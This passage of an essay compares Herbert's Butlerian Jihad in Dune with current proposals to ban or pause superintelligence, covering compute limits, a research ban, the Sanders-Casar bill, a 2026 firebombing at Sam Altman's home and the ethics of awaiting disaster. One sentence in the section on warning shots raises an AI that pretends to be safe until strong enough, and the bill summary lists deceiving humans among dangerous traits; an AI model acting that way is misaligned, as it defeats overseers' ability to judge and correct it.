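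Critics apply the label even more widely. Blaze Media's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!* rejects any real-life Jihad and counts calls for airstrikes on data centres as "jihad-like options", whether or not the people making them mention *Dune*.

### "Likeness", "counterfeit" and current proposals

Herbert words the commandment in more than one way. When Paul recites it to Mohiam, it forbids a machine "in the likeness of a man's mind", while the glossary has "a human mind" instead. Settecase points out that Mohiam then tells Paul the scripture should have said, "Thou shalt not make a machine to counterfeit a human mind."

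"Likeness" echoes the biblical commandment against graven images and forbids resemblance. "Counterfeit" suggests an imitation passed off as real. A chatbot that poses as a person breaks both versions. A program that reasons much as people do but always says it is a program arguably breaks only the first. A superintelligence that thought nothing like a human and never pretended to be one might break neither. This is a serious defect for anyone worried about losing control of AI, because the danger depends on what a system can do and hardly at all on whether it resembles us.

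Current proposals to restrict AI tend to define what they forbid by its capabilities or by the resources used to make it. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. This is a pause, despite the word "prohibition", because it has conditions for ending.

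The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who helped found that institute, proposes limits on computation in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Under his proposal, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total, or run one at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. An inspector can check whether a model complies without knowing what it can do, and a developer can tell before training whether a planned model would exceed the limit. This answers de Vries's complaint that one must build a system to test it. The weakness is that the same amount of computation produces a more capable model as methods improve. If researchers halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a system that takes 10²⁸ operations today would fit under the limit in a little over three years.

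Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want to ban the research that produces those improvements. In *Why a research ban?*, on the book's website, they recall that a single 2017 paper made it practical to train useful AI on specialised commercial chips, which started the current generation of language models. A few more such breakthroughs might let people train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, and any measure to prevent superintelligence would then have to be far more intrusive. They expect that making it illegal to publish clever new algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all companies, leaving the police and intelligence agencies to deal with the rest.

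The figure of 99.9 per cent is a guess, and the remaining tenth of a per cent may include the most determined researchers. But Yudkowsky and Soares want to slow research down a great deal, which doesn't require perfect obedience. Their proposal is narrower than Herbert's taboo because it would leave calculators alone, but it is stricter in one way, because it would forbid publishing an idea and the commandment only forbids making a machine.

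US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September 2026 that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and halt the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to twenty years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that current employees of leading AI companies support the bill and that it "faces long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants Congress to confront the risks of superintelligence, asked for "a more measured approach".

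The definition is broader than the bill's name suggests. Sanders and Casar's summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so, whereas press reports described the target as AI that exceeds human cognition. Superintelligence normally means surpassing people, and the best general models of 2026 arguably already match them on a broad range of tasks. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions.

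In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that AI already in use has these traits, and that the sponsors themselves say so. This looks like a sound reading of the bill, at least on deception. A supporter could reply that if today's systems already have dangerous abilities, the law ought to cover them. But then the sponsors are proposing to remove existing products as well as prevent future ones, and Roll Call quotes Casar saying that the bill would not pause all AI.

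The sponsors' summary of the bill, Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a research ban, and the Statement on Superintelligence do not mention *Dune*. Hoel, Settecase and Compact's essayist do, and they are mostly trying to change how readers feel about AI. Objections to Herbert's commandment therefore don't count against the bill, which has to be judged by its own definitions.

### Three machines under five rules

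The rules diverge when applied to particular machines, such as a pocket calculator, a specialised model that only designs proteins, and a general-purpose model that can design proteins as well as write essays and software.

| Rule | Calculator | Specialised protein model | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Likeness of a human mind" | Allowed if read literally | Allowed if read literally | Forbidden |
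| "Counterfeit a human mind" | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden if it passes for a person |
| Hoel's test, without the clause on consciousness | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Aguirre's limit on training | Allowed | Allowed at present sizes | Depends on its size |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Allowed | Forbidden if it helps to design biological weapons | Probably forbidden |

Everyone except Herbert's characters would readily permit a calculator. At a thousand operations a second, it would take more than two million times the age of the universe to reach Aguirre's limit. A strict judge could call it a likeness of the human mind because it does arithmetic, but would then have to forbid the abacus too.

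The protein model is a harder case. No person can work out a useful new protein by looking at a chain of amino acids, so the model is hardly a likeness of a human mind. It is specialised, as Hoel requires, and Compact's exemption for laboratory research would probably cover it unless officials classed it as generative. It is also small by the standards of general models. ESM3, a large protein model released by EvolutionaryScale in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a thousandth of what Aguirre would permit. Yet a tool for designing useful proteins may also help someone to design a toxin, and giving such help is one of the precursor characteristics on Casar's list. A rule based on generality or size will miss this danger.

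For the general-purpose model, the computation limit gives the least predictable result. A common rule of thumb is that the number of operations needed for training equals six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). A model with a trillion parameters trained on twenty trillion tokens is legal because it needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, while one with ten trillion parameters trained on a hundred trillion tokens is illegal because it needs 6 × 10²⁷. Both may design proteins, and both would fail Hoel's test.

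This model is also the best illustration of de Vries's point that wanted and forbidden abilities can be inseparable. If it designs proteins by general reasoning, nobody can remove that reasoning and keep the designs. How much a ban would set back medicine then depends on whether specialised models directed by human scientists can find the same proteins. Where they can, Hoel gives up little except speed. Any protein that only the general model can find would give de Vries the example that self-driving cars did not.

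## The war and the world after it

Hoel, Sanders and Casar want governments to impose their bans through ordinary law. Herbert's commandment came out of a ninety-three-year crusade, and the people who obey it in *Dune* live under an emperor and hereditary nobles. Critics of a new Jihad object both to how people won the ban and to the society that followed.

### Holy war as a means

Herbert says little about the fighting, and none of it is flattering. In *Chapterhouse: Dune* (1985), his last novel in the series, Odrade, the leader of the Bene Gesserit, realises that "mob motivation" drove the Jihad. McBryde notes that this is Herbert's final reference to the war and reads it as a warning about moral panic. The phrase describes what drove the crusaders and leaves open whether they were right. Odrade's order has also spent millennia manipulating crowds and has no reason to admire them. But Herbert's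 distrust of holy war is also evident in *Dune Messiah*, where Paul estimates that the jihad his own followers fought has killed sixty-one billion people.

A man accused of attacking the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in April 2026 had used the online alias "Butlerian Jihadist". At about four in the morning on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home and set a gate alight. Nobody was injured. Less than an hour later a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and, according to the criminal complaint, told guards he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside". Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, report that police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a twenty-year-old from Texas, and found kerosene, incendiary devices and a document about "our impending extinction".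 The authorities allege that he wrote in the document that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to lead by example. According to the economics writer James Pethokoukis, in *Less ‘Dune,’ more ‘Foundation’* (2026), he used the alias in his writings about extinction and on a Discord server run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development.

Federal prosecutors charged him with destroying property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that in US law includes firebombs. Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reports that San Francisco's district attorney added attempted murder, attempted arson and other charges. He pleaded not guilty in May. His public defender called the case "a property crime at best" and said he was suffering from acute psychosis. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator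 In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. As of 8 July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though the defence was not seeking it for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

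The campaign groups disowned him at once. PauseAI said that he had no role in the group and had posted 34 messages on its server in about two years, none of them an explicit call to violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI, which protests outside AI companies' offices, said that he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting after someone firmly said yes. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, also writes that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence during an internal dispute, allegedly assaulted a colleague, and disappeared. In November 2025 callers had told the police that he was threatening to murder people at OpenAI. Stop AI says it removed him that year.

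Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. She is probably right about some of them. But any warning about a great danger can do this, even a correct one, so the risk doesn't settle whether people should give this warning. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, worries more about what happens when nobody listens. He says the Luddites turned to violence after people had ignored their concerns.

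McBryde's narrower complaint, which is harder to answer, is his fear that people will treat the slogan as a "permission slip for vigilante violence". Campaigners who want a pause because they fear extinction must talk about extinction, but they can do so without calling their campaign a holy war. Pethokoukis quotes the AI critic Émile P. Torres predicting that crowds will fight a "posthuman elite" in "a bloody-if-need-be Butlerian jihad". Such language is unlikely to help anyone lobbying Congress. Still, one man's alias is weak evidence that the slogan causes violence. Moreno-Gama allegedly gave extinction as his reason, and he could have found that idea in plenty of nonfiction.

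In a Blaze Media essay, James Poulos objects to the Jihad on religious grounds. He argues that for five centuries Westerners have fought wars whose ends seemed sacred enough to excuse any means, slaughtering millions and inventing ever stronger weapons. Many people now hope that superhuman technology will free them from this cycle, so he finds it especially disturbing that others propose to stop the technology with another holy war. He wants people to freely press the "off" button instead. Poulos thinks the most important detail in the story is that humanity had to irradiate Earth to beat the machines, but this comes from the prequels. His remedy also depends on the people who control the button, most of whom want to keep the machines running.

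Someone who wants AI restricted by law can accept nearly all of Poulos's argument. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, describes her aim as "democratic change through democratic means". But laws also rest on force. Sanders and Casar would send offenders to prison, and Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international moratorium. A government acting under a published treaty is more accountable than a man with a firebomb, but an airstrike could still start a war.

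### Did the Pope declare the Jihad?

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching. Social media users announced that he had declared the Butlerian Jihad. They illustrated the news with film stills of Paul Atreides, who lived millennia after the Jihad, as Nasha Niva points out. Garland's magazine column *The Pope has declared holy war on AI* (2026) carried the label "The New Butlerian Jihad".

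The encyclical is much milder than that. In *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo XIV writes that technology is neither "a force antagonistic to humanity" nor "inherently evil", but that it is never neutral, because it takes on the character of the people who design, finance, regulate and use it. His statement that AI "needs to be disarmed" probably encouraged the comparison. According to Mission Societies' *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI*, he reached this view after hearing troubling accounts of autonomous weapons, and of algorithms that deny people health care, work or security based on prejudiced data. He acknowledged that the phrase was forceful and said he wanted to awaken consciences.

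Pope Leo asks for oversight and for limits on particular uses, but he doesn't forbid building thinking machines. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast recalled that some people on the religious right had asked for a Butlerian jihad and were upset when the Pope didn't call one. The literary work Leo explicitly refers to is *The Lord of the Rings*, as McBryde notes in *Refuse Dystopia*. If his argument resembles any account of the Jihad, it is the one about domination by the machines' owners.

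### Does a ban need a disaster first?

In Herbert's novels, *The Dune Encyclopedia* and the prequels, people revolt after machines or their owners have seriously harmed them. Only the Erewhonians, in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, turn against machines because of harm they predict. If real people would also support a lasting ban only after being harmed, anyone who wants one has to ask whether to let some of the harm happen.

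The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne have argued that preventing AI accidents may backfire. Accidents could act as warning shots, so it might be better to allow some and use them to win support for a ban. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred reply that they doubt it is permissible to let people come to serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never arrive. They also doubt that the strategy would work. Companies can dismiss a small accident as a glitch they have fixed, and after a very large one it may be too late. There may also be no warning if a dangerous system pretends to be safe until it is strong enough not to need to.

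Sterri and Skjelbred prefer to rely on anger over lost jobs. Mass unemployment is hard to dismiss as a glitch, and unions have more members and more international reach than AI safety organisations. But the job losses have to come fast. If they are gradual, governments can quiet discontent with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for failing to retrain. The two philosophers therefore suggest that people who want a ban might, in the short run, support faster automation and oppose measures that soften it, because "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion".

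They concede that sudden unemployment under their plan could bring authoritarians to power, raise the risk of war, and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. They also concede that the plan would need one group of activists to speed up automation while another organises the workers it hurts, and that it would probably collapse once the workers found out.

Their moral defence is weaker than they acknowledge. They say automation is an acceptable way to harm people, largely because it makes almost everyone better off in the long run. But activists who speed up automation to get advanced AI banned intend to prevent many of those gains, so the workers harmed would not receive the usual compensation.

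Governments have banned some technologies without a disaster prompting them. They agreed to prohibit blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had started using them, and many countries outlawed human reproductive cloning although nobody had cloned a person. These precedents are encouraging, but neither ban required much sacrifice, since few people expected to get rich from either technology.

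### What the ban cost

Humanity in *Dune* seems to have lost a great deal by getting rid of computers. People live in a rigid class system. The Bene Gesserit have manipulated noble marriages for ninety generations to breed a man with the powers they want. Near the end of the first novel, Paul senses that the whole human race has grown stale. McBryde concludes that the Jihad in Herbert's text leads to stagnation rather than liberation.

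The ban did not cause all of this. As DiTommaso pointed out, the nobles' assembly is far older than the revolt, so great houses and computers had existed side by side. The breeding programme is more closely tied to the ban, because an order that wants better minds but may not build them has to breed or train them.

The clearest harm from the ban is the Spacing Guild's monopoly. Without computers, everyone who travels or trades between planets depends on the Guild's navigators. The navigators need melange, which comes from a single desert planet, so everyone also depends on whoever controls that planet. The monopoly depends on the ban, and it ends later in the series when the Ixians sell machines that can do the navigators' work. Similarly, if a real law froze AI at its present level, the companies that own the best models might never face a better competitor.

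Mohiam claims a benefit to weigh against these costs, which is that losing the "crutch" of thinking machines forced human minds to develop. Mentats and navigators do have extraordinary abilities, but they are a small elite, and Mohiam belongs to one of the schools that trained it. Herbert gives no sign that a labourer on a Harkonnen estate thinks any better than people did before the revolt. Even a duke who asks his Mentat for a calculation is still relying on help, from a person instead of a machine.

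Pethokoukis thinks Americans should fear slow growth most. He argues that when the economy hardly grows, people come to believe that anyone else's gain must be their loss. He prefers Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels to *Dune*. In the novels, the mathematician Hari Seldon foresees a series of crises in the fall of a galactic empire, and people come through them if they keep their nerve and avoid rash mistakes. But Seldon's followers have good reason to stay calm because he has calculated that things will probably turn out well, and nobody has done that calculation for AI. Even Seldon fails to predict a mutant who wrecks his plan for a time.

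A ban on superintelligence alone would also allow most of the growth that Pethokoukis wants. He says that advanced AI can speed up the economy without progress towards beyond-human intelligence. Hospitals, laboratories and offices could keep their computers and the AI they already use. His objection is stronger against Sanders and Casar's bill, which covers much more than superintelligence.

### How long it held

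The commandment is about 10,300 years old by the calendar of *Dune* when Paul recites it to Mohiam, and nearly everyone still obeys it. The exceptions are also old. According to Herbert's glossary, the machine-making planets Ix and Richese escaped the more severe effects of the Jihad. Thousands of years after Paul, even the emperor Leto II, who is supposed to uphold the ban, has the Ixians make him a device that records his thoughts.

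Herbert doesn't explain why everyone else complied for so long. Religion is part of the reason, but self-interest probably helped, because the Guild, the Mentats and the Bene Gesserit all sold skills that a good computer would have made cheap. A ban on superintelligence would have far fewer powerful supporters, because the richest technology companies stand to lose from it. Pethokoukis recalls that Elon Musk praised Herbert in 2014 for advocating limits on machine intelligence, yet Musk later began building advanced AI himself.

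Leto's vision of machines hunting the last humans is the most serious objection within the story to relying on the commandment, because the machines would have come despite more than ten thousand years of prohibition. Leto responds by making humans harder to hunt down rather than by tightening the ban. He rules as a tyrant for about 3,500 years, breeds people whom no prescient hunter can track, and confines humanity so tightly that after his death people scatter too widely for any one enemy to find them all.

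A supporter of a ban could rightly call ten thousand years of safety a splendid result, but Herbert's people wasted the time. They abhorred thinking machines, so hardly anyone studied the technology except the Ixians, who considered building a self-improving weapon. A pause is supposed to give researchers time to learn how to control AI, and a taboo that drove them out of the field would defeat that purpose. Sterri and Skjelbred see the same risk in a ban led by workers, who might distrust safety research because it could lead back to the systems that took their jobs. They hope that unions would learn to distinguish safety research from work on building those systems.

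### What an invented war is evidence for

Herbert made all of this up, which limits what either side can prove with it. In a 2007 essay, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", Yudkowsky complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people asked whether he meant something like the *Terminator* films. He objected that a screenwriter's choices are no evidence of what real machines will do.

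An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Herbert would almost certainly have written the same novel whether or not banning computers tends to produce feudalism, because he wanted dukes and emperors for his plot. *Dune* should therefore not change a reader's opinion about whether such bans tend to produce feudalism.

Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less likely to come true. If a forecast needs five things to happen in turn, and each has an even chance once the one before it has happened, the whole sequence has a probability of about 3 per cent. Yudkowsky also worried about people who know that a film is fiction but still base their predictions on its plot, adjusting it a little, and so never consider outcomes that no one has filmed.

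Herbert had worked as a reporter and thought hard about how people follow leaders, and some of what he noticed may be true of real movements. The evidence for it would be whatever he observed, which readers can look for in history. *Dune* is a good source of hypotheses, such as the idea that a ban enriches whoever sells the substitute. To find out how often bans last or fail, people have to study real ones, like the treaty on biological weapons.

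Stories can help people find out what they value. Someone who would refuse to live as one of Samuel Butler's well-fed human pets cares about more than safety and comfort, and forecasts about AI can't show that this person is mistaken. "Man may not be replaced" expresses the same kind of commitment. It gives a reason to want some limit, but it doesn't determine which systems to forbid or how much to give up by forbidding them.

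Branwen thinks Herbert describes the Jihad too thinly for it to guide policy. Herbert never explains how the crusaders found hidden computers or what they did with the people who knew how to build more. A government that banned superintelligence would need to answer both questions within a year.
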